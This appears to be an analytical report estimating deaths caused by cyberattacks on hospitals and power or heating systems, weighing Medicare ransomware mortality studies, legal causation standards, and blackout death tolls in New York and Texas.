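None of these standards produces the true figure of 20. A criminal court would count no deaths in either group. A civil court would count none among the very ill patients and ten too many among the others. Safety reviewers could link the delay to every death, including deaths that no treatment would have prevented. Real investigators have medical records and perhaps an autopsy, so they can sometimes distinguish patients who died because of the delay from those who would have died anyway, but often not well enough to reach the true figure.

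A threshold of more than 50 deaths is hardest to apply to the first group, because the same attack would count as causing no deaths in a civil court and as many as 80 in a series of safety reviews.

The state laws' phrase "materially contribute" seems closest to the safety reviewers' "contributing factor", because both allow a death to have several causes. But "materially" should exclude factors that made only a trivial difference, which safety reviewers do not need to exclude.

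English coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, sometimes use almost the same words as the state laws. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm, describes an inquest, unrelated to any cyberattack, into the death of a man from blood clots at a London hospital. Staff had not given him blood-thinning medication for 14 days. He had also been immobile, had a high body mass index and had recently had Covid-19. The coroner found that all of these factors "materially contributed" to a clot in his lungs. On this reading, a lapse in care can materially contribute to a death even if the patient's own poor health also contributed.

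An English inquest does not bind an American court, and a Californian judge could look instead to the state's own negligence law, under which the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Conduct usually fails that test if the same harm would have happened without it. If judges read the same condition into "materially contribute", most deaths of very ill patients would again not count.

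The Düsseldorf death would not count under any of these standards if Hartmann was right that the delay made no difference, though a safety reviewer might still have reported the diversion as a problem to fix. The Alabama death probably would count if Parnell's messages are accurate, because a doctor who would have operated did not see the readings that warranted surgery.

The London death is harder to classify because King's has not published enough information about the case. If a prompt test result would have led doctors to a treatment that was likely to work, the delay was surely material. If the result would only have confirmed an untreatable condition, the death might not belong in a casualty count, even if the delay offers lessons.

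### Why so few deaths are on record

In most places, nobody is required to look for deaths caused by cyberattacks on hospitals. In 2020, legislators in North Rhine-Westphalia, the German state that includes Düsseldorf, asked how many cyberattacks on critical infrastructure had delayed treatment or killed patients in the previous five years. The state government replied that it kept no specific statistics and that a complete answer would require going through every cybercrime investigation by hand.

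Regional authorities reported that Düsseldorf was the only such case at a hospital large enough to count as critical infrastructure. However, only 5–10% of German hospitals reach that cut-off, which Teichmann puts at about 30,000 inpatient cases a year.

A ransomware attack disrupted Ireland's hospitals in 2021, and scores of patients had treatment for cancer and other serious conditions postponed. Irish health executives said they had no figures on the harm to patients, according to Claims Journal.

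King's found its case because it routinely investigates unexpected deaths. These investigations are much less likely to catch a death that doctors expected. If a patient with advanced heart failure dies in June instead of September because of a late test, the death may look normal. Harm from postponed appointments can also take months or years to appear. Helen Hughes, who runs the charity Patient Safety Learning, told Digital Health News that the effect of such delays on people with chronic conditions "will only be seen over time". A patient whose cancer spread during a postponed scan may die long after the review has closed.

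The attack can also destroy evidence of how long care was delayed. Electronic records show when a doctor ordered a test, when the result came back and who read it. Staff who switch to paper during an emergency will record some of this late or not at all, and an investigator then has to rely on their memories.

Hospitals have good reasons not to publicise findings that link a death to a failed computer system. Such findings could help the family's lawyers, and one successful suit may encourage others. Rachel Rose, a lawyer who was not involved in the Alabama case, told McGee that there may have been other deaths that never led to a lawsuit because causation is so hard to prove. Settlement terms may also stay secret, as they did in Alabama.

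Even in London, where the health service formally reviewed the harm, the public learned much of the result from journalists. Synnovis and the two main hospital groups declined to comment on the January figures. NHS England's official account, *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), was published five months after King's confirmed the death. It covers the delayed appointments and the stolen data but does not mention the death or the harm review.

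The true number may be small despite under-recording. People can also blame an attack for a death it did not cause, as happened in Düsseldorf, and a dramatic story attracts far more attention than a correction. But missed deaths probably outnumber false attributions, because a false attribution requires someone to notice a death and connect it to an attack, while a death is missed if everyone assumes the patient died of their illness.

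A death can also take a long time to become public, because effects on patients take longer to establish than diversions or cancellations. King's confirmed its patient's death a year after the Synnovis attack. The Associated Press's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reported that an incident in October 2026 forced the University of New Mexico Health System to send ambulances to other hospitals and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics. At the same pace, a similar finding in New Mexico would not appear until autumn 2027.

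## Studies of mortality after hospital ransomware

Researchers can detect statistical deaths, which investigations of individual patients miss, by comparing death rates during attacks with those of similar patients elsewhere.

The best evidence comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. It studies American hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Patients already in hospital when ransomware struck were 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points more likely to die there, depending on the comparison. Several smaller studies also link attacks to deaths, but most have weaker designs, and an analysis of English hospitals found no rise in deaths.

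### How the Medicare study works

Hannah Neprash, a health economist, told the podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that she got the idea for her research from a ransom negotiator's remark on the show that nobody could predict where or when the next attack would come. A hospital that can't foresee an attack can't move its sickest patients out beforehand, so the patients on its wards that day should be much like those on any other day.

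McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's October 2023 working paper, also called *Hacked to Pieces?*, describes the data. The team used a threat-monitoring company's records, the federal register of data breaches and news reports to list 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these attacks, 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the list to Medicare claims, the bills hospitals submit, which show when each patient arrived and left and whether the patient left alive.

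The study includes patients admitted to hospital in the five weeks before an attack. Some had left by the time the attack began, and others were still there. Simply comparing these two groups would be misleading, because sicker patients stay longer. Even without an attack, patients still in hospital on any given day are more likely to die than those who have already left.

To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison at control hospitals and subtracted that gap from the gap at the attacked hospitals, a method called difference-in-differences. At the control hospitals, patients who were still there on the day of the attack had a death rate 2.77 percentage points higher than patients who had already left. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 3.95 points. The difference, 1.18 points, is the estimated effect of the attack before adjusting for differences between patients.

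The full calculation can be written as one equation, here with simplified symbols:

*Y = α + γ + β₁E + β₂A + δ(E × A) + θX + ε*

*Y* is 1 if the patient died in hospital and 0 otherwise. *E* is 1 if the patient was still in hospital when staff discovered the attack, and *A* is 1 if the hospital was one of those attacked. *α* accounts for each hospital's usual death rate, and *γ* accounts for the day of the week and the time of year. *X* stands for the patient's characteristics, such as age, chronic illnesses and whether the stay involved intensive care, and *ε* stands for everything the equation leaves out.

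The coefficient *β₁* accounts for the higher risk of patients with longer stays, which exists at every hospital, and *β₂* accounts for any general difference between attacked hospitals and the rest. The coefficient *δ* applies only to patients caught in an attack, for whom *E* and *A* are both 1. A *δ* of 0.0127 means 1.27 extra deaths per 100 such patients.

The team used two sets of control hospitals. The first were similar hospitals in the same state but in a different hospital region, far enough away that they were unlikely to have received patients diverted by the attack. The second were hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. The second set is useful because ransomware gangs don't choose victims at random. According to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, attacked hospitals had average revenue of $361 million, compared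 with $222 million for the others. Hospitals attacked later should share whatever attracted gangs to the earlier victims.

The method still assumes that, without the attack, the gap between the two groups of patients would have been the same at attacked and control hospitals. Nobody can check this directly, but the appendix to the published paper shows that ten measures of a hospital's patients and performance, including its death rate the week before, did not predict when an attack would come. Attackers prefer weekends, but this would not bias the result because any weekend effect would also appear at the control hospitals. A local wave of Covid-19 could distort the figures for one attack, but is unlikely to have done so for dozens.

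### What happened during the attacks

Patient numbers fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The working paper reports that 26% fewer patients arrived by ambulance at attacked hospitals' emergency departments, and that revenue from outpatient scans and other imaging fell by 44%. The share of admissions for heart attacks, strokes and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also fell.

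Because of these changes, the main estimate leaves out patients who arrived after the attack started. A hospital that sends stroke patients elsewhere may see its death rate fall even if its care has got worse, but turning away new patients doesn't change which patients had already been admitted.

The table gives the estimated rise in deaths among those patients, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

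| Outcome and control hospitals | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital, hospitals in the same state | 0.77 (−0.05 to 1.59) | 1.27 (0.41 to 2.13) |
| Deaths in hospital, hospitals attacked later | 1.23 (0.31 to 2.15) | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) |
| Deaths within 30 days, hospitals in the same state | 0.17 (−0.83 to 1.17) | Not in abstract or appendix |
| Deaths within 30 days, hospitals attacked later | 0.29 (−0.77 to 1.35) | Not in abstract or appendix |

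Both published estimates for deaths in hospital are clearly above zero, but the true effect could be a third of the estimate or more than 1.5 times as large. The estimates are reasonably robust to changes in method. Some of the patient characteristics in the equation are questionable, because an attack could change who gets intensive care. But when Neprash and colleagues left out all the characteristics, the estimates were almost the same, at 1.18 and 1.36 points.

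Leaving out the two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and the Hackensack health system, makes more difference. The estimates fall only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but become less certain, and the interval for the first just reaches zero. The result therefore doesn't depend on one or two disasters, but the evidence from the other attacks is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

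The 34–38% rise given in the abstract is correct, but it is relative to an average death rate of about 3.7% across the patients in the study. Patients still in hospital when an attack began were sicker than average. Judging by the control hospitals, about 6% of them would have died in hospital anyway, so their death rate rose by closer to a fifth or a quarter. The figure to use for estimating how many people an attack kills is 1.3 or 1.4 extra deaths per 100 patients, because it doesn't depend on the choice of average.

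The working paper also found that worse attacks had larger effects, as one would expect if disruption was killing patients. In the 31 attacks for which news reports described ambulance diversion or delayed care, deaths in hospital rose by 1.28–1.87 points. Across all the attacks, deaths in hospital among Black patients rose by about 2.2 points. The researchers connect this to other evidence that Black patients fare worse when hospitals are under strain.

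Mortality was also 0.43–0.54 percentage points higher among patients admitted during the first week of an attack. This estimate is harder to interpret because the hospitals were turning some patients away. If they mostly turned away the sickest, the real effect on the patients they admitted would be larger.

### Why the estimates grew

The estimate rose from 0.77 points in the working paper to 1.27 in the published version, probably largely because the control hospitals changed. The working paper used every general hospital in the same state outside the attacked hospital's region. The published version kept only those that resembled the attacked hospitals, and the number of admissions in the comparison fell from 1.7 million to under 300,000.

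The narrower control group made sense because a large city hospital is a better guide than a small rural one to what would have happened at another large city hospital without an attack. According to the appendix, Critical Access Hospitals, which are very small and mostly rural, made up 28% of all possible control hospitals in 2019, compared with 20% of the matched group and 7% of the attacked hospitals.

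The revision is well within the study's margin of error, so the two versions don't contradict each other, but a sensible change of control group moved the estimate a long way. The estimate from the comparison with hospitals attacked later changed much less, from 1.23 to 1.40 points. Allowing for the uncertainty, both versions give similar results with either control group. The 20–35% rise cited in older articles, and by Neprash in the Tradeoffs interview, comes from the working paper.

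### Extra deaths, or deaths that would have happened anyway?

In the working paper, deaths in hospital rose, but deaths within 30 days, wherever they occurred, did not clearly rise. The 30-day estimates are about a quarter the size of the corresponding hospital estimates. This difference has three possible explanations with very different implications.

Some patients may have died in hospital instead of somewhere else, which would raise the number of hospital deaths even though the attack didn't kill them. For example, if an attack disables the system for arranging discharges to a hospice, a dying man who would have moved there on Thursday stays in hospital and dies on Saturday, the same day he would have died in the hospice.

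Other patients may have died slightly sooner than they otherwise would have. For example, a woman with heart failure who would have died at home ten days later might instead die on the ward because nobody saw her test results. The attack would have caused her death without changing the 30-day mortality figure, because she would have died within the 30 days anyway. The state laws set no minimum for how much life a person must lose, so her death could count towards the casualty threshold, unlike the man's.

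The remaining possibility is that 30-day deaths did rise and the study was too imprecise to detect it. The confidence intervals run from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 1.2 or 1.3, so they include rises as large as those found for deaths in hospital. (The working paper also describes the 30 days as starting at discharge in one place and at admission in another. If they start at admission, some of the 30 days had already passed when the attack began.)

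The published abstract and appendix report effects only on in-hospital mortality, so they do not answer the question. A note in the appendix still mentions deaths within 30 days and readmissions, but the table above it has no columns for them.

The larger effect of severe attacks is weak evidence too that attacks killed patients, since a worse attack would also delay more discharges. Attacks probably did kill some patients, given how much hospitals lost in scans, records and monitoring. But the 30-day figures are a good reason not to assume that every patient counted as an extra death in hospital would otherwise have lived for months or years.

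### Where "42 to 67 deaths" comes from

Articles about hospital ransomware often say that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. *Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, a blog post by the security company ThreatDown, introduces the figure with "we estimate", but ThreatDown did no such study and was evidently repeating the researchers. SecureWorld wrongly attributes the figure to the team's 2022 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, which counted attacks and disruptions. Neprash agreed in the Tradeoffs interview that the 2022 paper could not establish whether patients were harmed.

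The working paper doesn't contain the figure, but it almost certainly supplied the ingredients. The ratio of 42 to 67 is the same as the ratio of 0.77 to 1.23, the paper's two estimates of the rise in deaths. Both ends of the range imply about 5,450 patients in hospital when the attacks began:

- 5,450 × 0.77% = 42 deaths
- 5,450 × 1.23% = 67 deaths

That is about 33 patients for each of the 163 hospitals. This is plausible because the attacked hospitals each admitted around nine Medicare patients a day, so 33 would be fewer than four days' admissions.

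If this reconstruction is correct, the figure of 42 to 67 deaths is out of date. Multiplying the same 5,450 patients by the published estimates of 1.27% and 1.40% gives 69 to 76 deaths. Both ranges greatly understate the uncertainty because they run between two central estimates, not the ends of a confidence interval. With the published margins of error, the total could be from about 20 to 125 deaths, or between a quarter of a death and two deaths per attack.

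The figure also covers only patients on traditional Medicare, which excludes most people under 65 and older people in Medicare's private plans. It seems to exclude patients admitted after an attack began, patients whose ambulances went elsewhere and anyone harmed by a cancelled appointment. But it includes any deaths that merely happened in hospital instead of at home. SecureWorld is probably right that the total for all patients was higher, but nobody has measured it.

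### Hospitals next door

When an attacked hospital turns ambulances away, its neighbours have to take them. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced emergency patients. About a quarter of American hospital regions had at least one attacked hospital during the study period, so the attacks affected many more hospitals than they hit directly.

Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already admitted to these neighbouring hospitals. For all hospitals in the same region, the estimated rise was 0.13 points, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.42, which rules out a rise close to the one at the attacked hospitals. For the nearest neighbours alone, where one would expect the most strain, the interval runs from −0.87 to 0.93 points, which is too wide to rule out much.

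Two studies from San Diego had more worrying results. In 2021, a month-long attack disrupted four hospitals that Michigan Public (2023) identifies as belonging to Scripps Health. Researchers at the University of California San Diego studied two emergency departments nearby, where waiting times increased, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). WAMC's *A cyberattack on one hospital can disrupt an entire network* (2023) reports that the departments had over 600 more arrivals and more than twice as many strokes as in the four weeks before the attack. Stroke cases rose because ambulances were bringing in patients who would otherwise have gone to Scripps.

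This study, published in 2023, measured crowding and delay, so linking them to deaths requires other evidence. Some comes from marathons, which close roads. Zacharakos, in *Studies show ransomware has already caused patient deaths*, cites a 2017 study in which ambulance journeys took about 32% longer on race days and patients admitted on those days died more often. Because these delays didn't involve a cyberattack, the study isolates the effect of delay better than most research on cyberattacks does.

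The other San Diego study, by Pham and colleagues in 2024, covered people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it. This is by far the largest effect in any of these studies, but it probably rests on very few patients. A rate of 4.5% could mean one survivor out of 22, in which case two more survivors would have tripled it.

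A fall that large is unlikely to be chance, even with 22 patients, since a 40% survival rate would have meant about nine survivors. But the attack may not explain all of it, because the patients during the attack may have happened to be older or sicker. Any ambulances coming from further away would also have brought patients who had gone longer without a heartbeat and had poorer chances at any hospital, although the attack would have caused those longer journeys.

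The San Diego results are compatible with the Medicare study's finding for neighbouring hospitals. Neprash and colleagues studied patients already admitted to those hospitals, who may have been little affected by crowding in the emergency department. Cardiac arrests are also so rare among hospital patients that even a large fall in survival would barely change the overall death rate. The San Diego attack was unusually severe, disrupting four hospitals for a month, whereas the Medicare estimate averages over many milder attacks. Researchers are also more likely to write a paper about an attack that overwhelmed their own emergency department than about one that didn't.

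### WannaCry in England

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world and locked computers at many English hospitals. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) used national hospital records to compare that week with a normal baseline. Infected hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions a day but no increase in deaths.

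The researchers counted deaths only in accident and emergency departments, so this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a patient went from there to a ward and died two days later, the figures would not include that death. This method would have left out nearly all the patients in the American study. Admissions also fell by much less than the 17–24% fall in patient numbers in America, so WannaCry may have disrupted the average infected hospital less.

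Another study appears to show the opposite. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* examined how well English hospitals shared records with family doctors, and included WannaCry as one of several background factors. It reported that hospitals affected by the attack scored 7.3 points higher on a mortality index in 2017 (confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1).

WannaCry can't plausibly have caused a difference that large. On the usual scale for such an index, 100 means that as many patients died as expected, so 7.3 points is about 7% more deaths over a whole year. To add that many in a single week of disruption, WannaCry would have had to raise that week's deaths to nearly five times the normal number, which hospitals would have noticed. More likely, hospitals with neglected computers had other problems that raised their death rates. The Medicare study avoids this source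 of error by comparing patients at the same hospital shortly before and during an attack.

### Heart attacks after data breaches

In a 2019 study, Choi, Johnson and Lehmann examined more than 3,000 American hospitals, about a tenth of which had reported a data breach. After a breach, there were up to 36 additional deaths a year for every 10,000 heart attacks, and suspected heart attack patients waited 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, a test that records the heart's electrical activity (Krebs on Security, 2019).

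Thirty-six in 10,000 is 0.36 percentage points, well below the Medicare study's estimates for patients hospitalized during a ransomware attack. Many of these breaches weren't attacks in the ordinary sense, though the result is often cited as evidence that cyberattacks kill. McGlave and colleagues point out that public data on breaches include lost laptops, which wouldn't delay an electrocardiogram, and staff who looked at records without permission.

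Choi and colleagues attribute the effect to security measures that hospitals added after a breach, such as extra login steps, which slowed doctors down. If so, some of the deaths came from the response to the breach rather than the breach itself. This would also explain why the effect lasted for years, whereas ransomware victims recovered their patient numbers within weeks. But breached hospitals may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and something else is more likely to change over several years.

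Unlike the Medicare study, this one found a rise in deaths within 30 days. It looked only at heart attacks, for which a few minutes can matter, so deaths could rise among these patients without a visible rise among hospital patients in general. NCC Group's *Understanding the impact of ransomware on patient outcomes* quotes the researchers' view that ransomware is more disruptive than the breaches they studied, which is a reasonable guess but one they couldn't test with their data.

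### CISA's analysis of excess deaths

In 2021, the Covid task force of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that excess deaths followed when intensive care beds filled up. The task force then looked at a late 2020 attack on the University of Vermont's hospital network. Regions hit by ransomware reached the level of hospital strain associated with excess deaths sooner than other parts of the same state, and stayed there longer, according to Zacharakos.

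Joshua Corman, the task force's chief strategist, said excess deaths would appear "two, four, and six weeks later", as quoted in Gulf News Blog's *The pandemic revealed the health risks of hospital ransomware attacks* (2021). He also said the team's data scientists considered Vermont a best case because people in other states were less healthy to begin with.

CISA inferred harm from the strain on hospitals rather than counting deaths caused by the attack, and it acknowledged that there were "no deaths directly attributed to hospital cyberattacks". The inference is shaky because Covid-19 both filled beds and killed people. Full beds would predict deaths in a pandemic even if crowding did no harm, and an attack that adds strain without adding infections may not have the same result. The analysis also covered only one attack on one hospital network, so it can't show whether Vermont was typical.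 It made it more plausible that ransomware could kill, but it gives no usable estimate of how many people.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

Security companies have sponsored surveys that ask hospitals about the effects of ransomware. In a 2021 survey, 22% of respondents said that ransomware had increased their death rates and 71% that it had lengthened patients' stays, according to TechSpot's *Ransomware attacks on hospitals impact patients with longer stays*. The Verge Today's *Hospitals say cyberattacks increase death rates and delay patient care* identifies the sponsor as Censinet, a cybersecurity company. In a 2022 survey of 517 health care leaders by the Ponemon Institute and Cynerio, which sells security for medical devices, 53% reported higher mortality.

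Zacharakos explains that 45% of the 517 people surveyed said attacks had harmed patients, and that 53% of this group reported higher mortality. That is about 24% of everyone surveyed, close to the earlier survey's 22%. A caption in the same article wrongly attributes the 53% to all the executives surveyed.

Even 24% is hard to believe as an observation, because a single hospital usually can't detect an effect as small as the one the Medicare study found. The average attacked hospital had around 33 Medicare inpatients when the attack began, so an extra 1.3 deaths per 100 patients is less than half a death. The same hospital would normally have eight or nine Medicare deaths a month, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about three. If ransomware had no effect, nearly half of attacked hospitals would still see more deaths in the month after an attack than in the month before.

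A few respondents may have known of a patient who died, or worked at a hospital that fared much worse than average. Most were probably reporting an impression, and people who have just been through weeks of disruption tend to assume that patients died. The survey answers on delays and longer stays are more reliable because staff can see those happen.

Hospitals' denials aren't much better as evidence, because hospitals have an interest in avoiding lawsuits, just as security companies have an interest in selling protection. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Zacharakos that nobody had conclusively linked a death to a cyberattack, but he also called the attacks "threat-to-life crimes".

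### Attacks since 2021

The data in the Medicare study end in 2021. The Health Management Academy has counted 65 cyberattacks on hospitals since 2022 that disrupted patient care (Van Alstin, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*, November 2026). The count is based on news reports and announcements, and it includes some incidents that hospitals had not reported to the federal government. Since 2021, hospitals may have become better at working on paper or more dependent on their computers, so the death rate during a recent attack could be lower or higher than the Medicare study's estimates.

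Most newer research measures disruption instead of deaths. Gotkine (2024), in *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*, reports that Abouk and Powell studied eight attacks that disrupted 15 Californian hospitals between 2014 and 2020 and found temporary falls in emergency visits and admissions. This independently supports the Medicare study's findings on visits and admissions. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?*, by Neprash's team, measures patient numbers and revenue.

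A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, caused the largest simultaneous disruption. It crashed computers around the world on 19 July 2024. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could measure. They classed 239 of the nearly 1,100 hospital internet services they examined as directly involved in patient care.

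Research on the outage did not measure deaths, although the outage is the closest recorded example of a single incident that disrupts hundreds of hospitals at once. The largest attack in the Medicare study affected 22 hospitals. When hundreds of hospitals fail together, the nearby hospitals that would normally take diverted patients may also be disrupted, and none of the mortality studies has tested how that affects deaths.

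*New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) announced in July that Neprash is leading a follow-up project on rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. The project aims to measure the damage that attacks cause and to work towards ways of keeping patients safe during them. A rural hospital may have no other hospital within an hour's drive, so an attack there could cause more deaths per patient than the current average suggests, though fewer patients would be at risk.

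## Attacks on electricity, heating and emergency calls

An attack on a power grid can affect hundreds of thousands of people at once, but most of them, unlike patients in a hospital, are healthy and can manage an evening without electricity. Hackers have cut off electricity or heating in Ukraine several times and sabotaged Polish energy plants in midwinter, and no investigation is known to have attributed a death to any of these attacks. However, the outages were short or contained, and longer blackouts with other causes have killed tens or hundreds of people.

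### How losing power kills

Cold is the most obvious danger in a power cut, because even gas boilers usually need electricity for their pumps and controls. Texas officials linked 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021 and attributed 161 of them to exposure to cold. In summer, people can die of heatstroke when fans and air conditioning stop. Cold and heat also strain the heart, so some of the deaths they cause look like ordinary heart attacks.

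Some people depend on electrical medical equipment at home, such as ventilators and machines that supply oxygen, and the batteries may last only a few hours. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, describes how these patients call ambulances or go to emergency departments when the power fails. The only death Portugal reported from the Iberian blackout of April 2025 was that of a woman on a ventilator.

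Other people die from what they use in place of mains power. A generator or charcoal grill can fill a closed room with carbon monoxide, and an unattended candle can start a fire. Carbon monoxide and fire caused four of the eight deaths officially reported from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

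A blackout also delays emergency care, because traffic lights go dark and lifts stop between floors. Mobile phone masts shut down once their batteries run out, so a person having a heart attack may be unable to call for help. Hospitals have generators, but pharmacies and family doctors often don't.

The death toll depends on how long the outage lasts, how cold or hot it is, and how many people lose power. Doubling the length of an outage probably more than doubles the deaths, because batteries, stored warmth and generator fuel protect people at first and then run out at about the same time. Ten hours without power on a mild spring day mainly endangers people who rely on medical machines, while three days without it at −10°C endangers almost everyone who cannot leave home.

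### Attacks on power and heating

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, so the longest outages lasted about six hours. A year later, hackers cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity supply for around an hour, shortly before midnight. Another attack caused an outage in October 2022 while Russian missiles were hitting Ukraine's grid. Mandiant, the security company that described the attack a year later, did not say how many people lost power.

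The attack on Lviv in January 2024 was potentially more dangerous, because it lasted longer and hit heating. Lviv has district heating, in which pipes carry hot water from central plants to apartment buildings. The security company Dragos reported that the attack left more than 600 buildings without heat for almost two days in sub-zero temperatures. The attack didn't cut off electricity, so residents could use electric heaters if they had them. No deaths or injuries were reported, but nobody has published a comparison of deaths in Lviv that week with the normal number.

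On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, found that the farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. Losing the power from all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid.

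At the large plant, security software blocked malware designed to destroy the company's data. The report doesn't establish that the software kept half a million customers from losing heat on a freezing night. Erasing the company's data would not necessarily have stopped its boilers, and staff might have kept the heat on manually.

The same campaign also hit a second, smaller heating plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, and came closer to causing an outage there. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, but operators reacted quickly and residents did not lose heat. The public did not learn of the attack until the report came out in August, seven months later.

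| Attack | Who lost service | Duration | Deaths or injuries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and central Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to 6 hours | None |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity supply | About 1 hour | None |
| Lviv, January 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings, heating only | Almost 2 days | None |
| Poland, December 2025 | No customers | A brief turbine stoppage at one plant | None |

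### Caracas, January 2026

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and much of the city lost power during the raid. If a cyberattack caused the outage, it would be among the largest known attacks on a power grid.

The evidence for a cyberattack comes mainly from American officials. President Trump said that "a certain expertise that we have" had largely turned off the city's lights. Unnamed officials then told the New York Times that the operation had used cyberattacks to cut the power and disable air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) presents the cyberattack as fact and rules out bombed equipment as the cause of the blackout.

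However, physical damage clearly played some part. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of significant damage to at least three substations. The conflict monitor Airwars (2026) reports that, according to Venezuela's state electricity company, the attack severely damaged two substations. When CyberScoop published Brumfield's article, neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outage. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the blackout to physical means, including graphite bombs (which short-circuit power lines), "and possibly cyber effects combined".

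These accounts can be reconciled. Ars Technica's *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity* (2026) relays the officials' statement that most residents lost power for only a few minutes, while some neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was seized lost it for three days. The brief citywide outage is the part easiest to attribute to a cyberattack, while wrecked substations could explain the longer local ones. No one has published technical evidence of the cyberattack, so its role is plausible but not established. There appears to be no estimate of how many people died because of the power cuts rather than the fighting.

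### Later reports

Reports of cyberattacks on power companies later in 2026 mostly concern office systems and websites. An intrusion at a Colorado electric cooperative in October disrupted billing and telephones, according to DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026). On 2 December, pro-Russian hackers took down the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor during blackouts that missile and drone strikes had caused. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, notes that residents used the site to cope with the power cuts. Without it, someone who relies on an oxygen machine could be unsure when to leave home.

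People can also mistake ordinary faults for attacks. After an outage in several Israeli cities on 26 November, a news report suggested that Iranian hackers might be responsible. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) warned that this was unconfirmed. The Israel Electric Corporation blamed a short circuit and restored power in about 20 minutes, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026).

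### New York, 2003

Because no known cyberattack has caused a long blackout over a large area, the best evidence on deaths comes from blackouts with other causes. On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut power across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. Parts of New York City had no electricity for about 29 hours.

Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that the blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in the city, a rise of 28%. They compared deaths on the blackout days with the number predicted by a statistical model that accounted for weather, season and longer trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% confidence interval 28% to 287%) and deaths from disease by 25% (12% to 41%). Most of the 90 deaths were from disease, so a count of accidental deaths alone would have missed them.

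Anderson and Bell suggested that climbing stairs, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies, heat and air pollution may all have contributed. According to Yamasaki and colleagues' *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (2024), the blackout began just after four in the afternoon, when the city was busy, and rescuers had to free people from about 800 lifts. The same failure at three in the morning would have trapped far fewer people.

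Yamasaki and colleagues concluded that a blackout around Tokyo after a 2019 typhoon had little effect on mortality. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite the same study as evidence that deaths rose 11% over three days. Both descriptions could be fair if the rise was too uncertain to distinguish from chance, but the study is not good evidence that blackouts usually cause deaths on the scale seen in New York.

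### Texas, 2021

The Texas blackout of February 2021 lasted longer and happened in much colder weather. Demand for heating rose as power plants and gas supplies froze, and the grid operator ordered power cuts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. At the peak, about 4.5 million homes had no electricity, and some went without it for days.

The state health department's final count was 246 deaths. Besides the 161 from cold, it included 25 people whose existing illness got worse, 22 killed in road accidents, 19 poisoned by carbon monoxide, ten killed in fires and nine who died after falls. Officials counted only deaths they could link to the storm, so the count would tend to miss people with heart disease who died in cold homes if their death certificates mentioned only the heart disease.

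BuzzFeed News compared deaths in the week of the storm with the number expected from earlier years and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Even the low end is well above the official count. Covid-19 was still killing many Texans that winter, which makes the expected number harder to estimate, but the official count is very likely too low.

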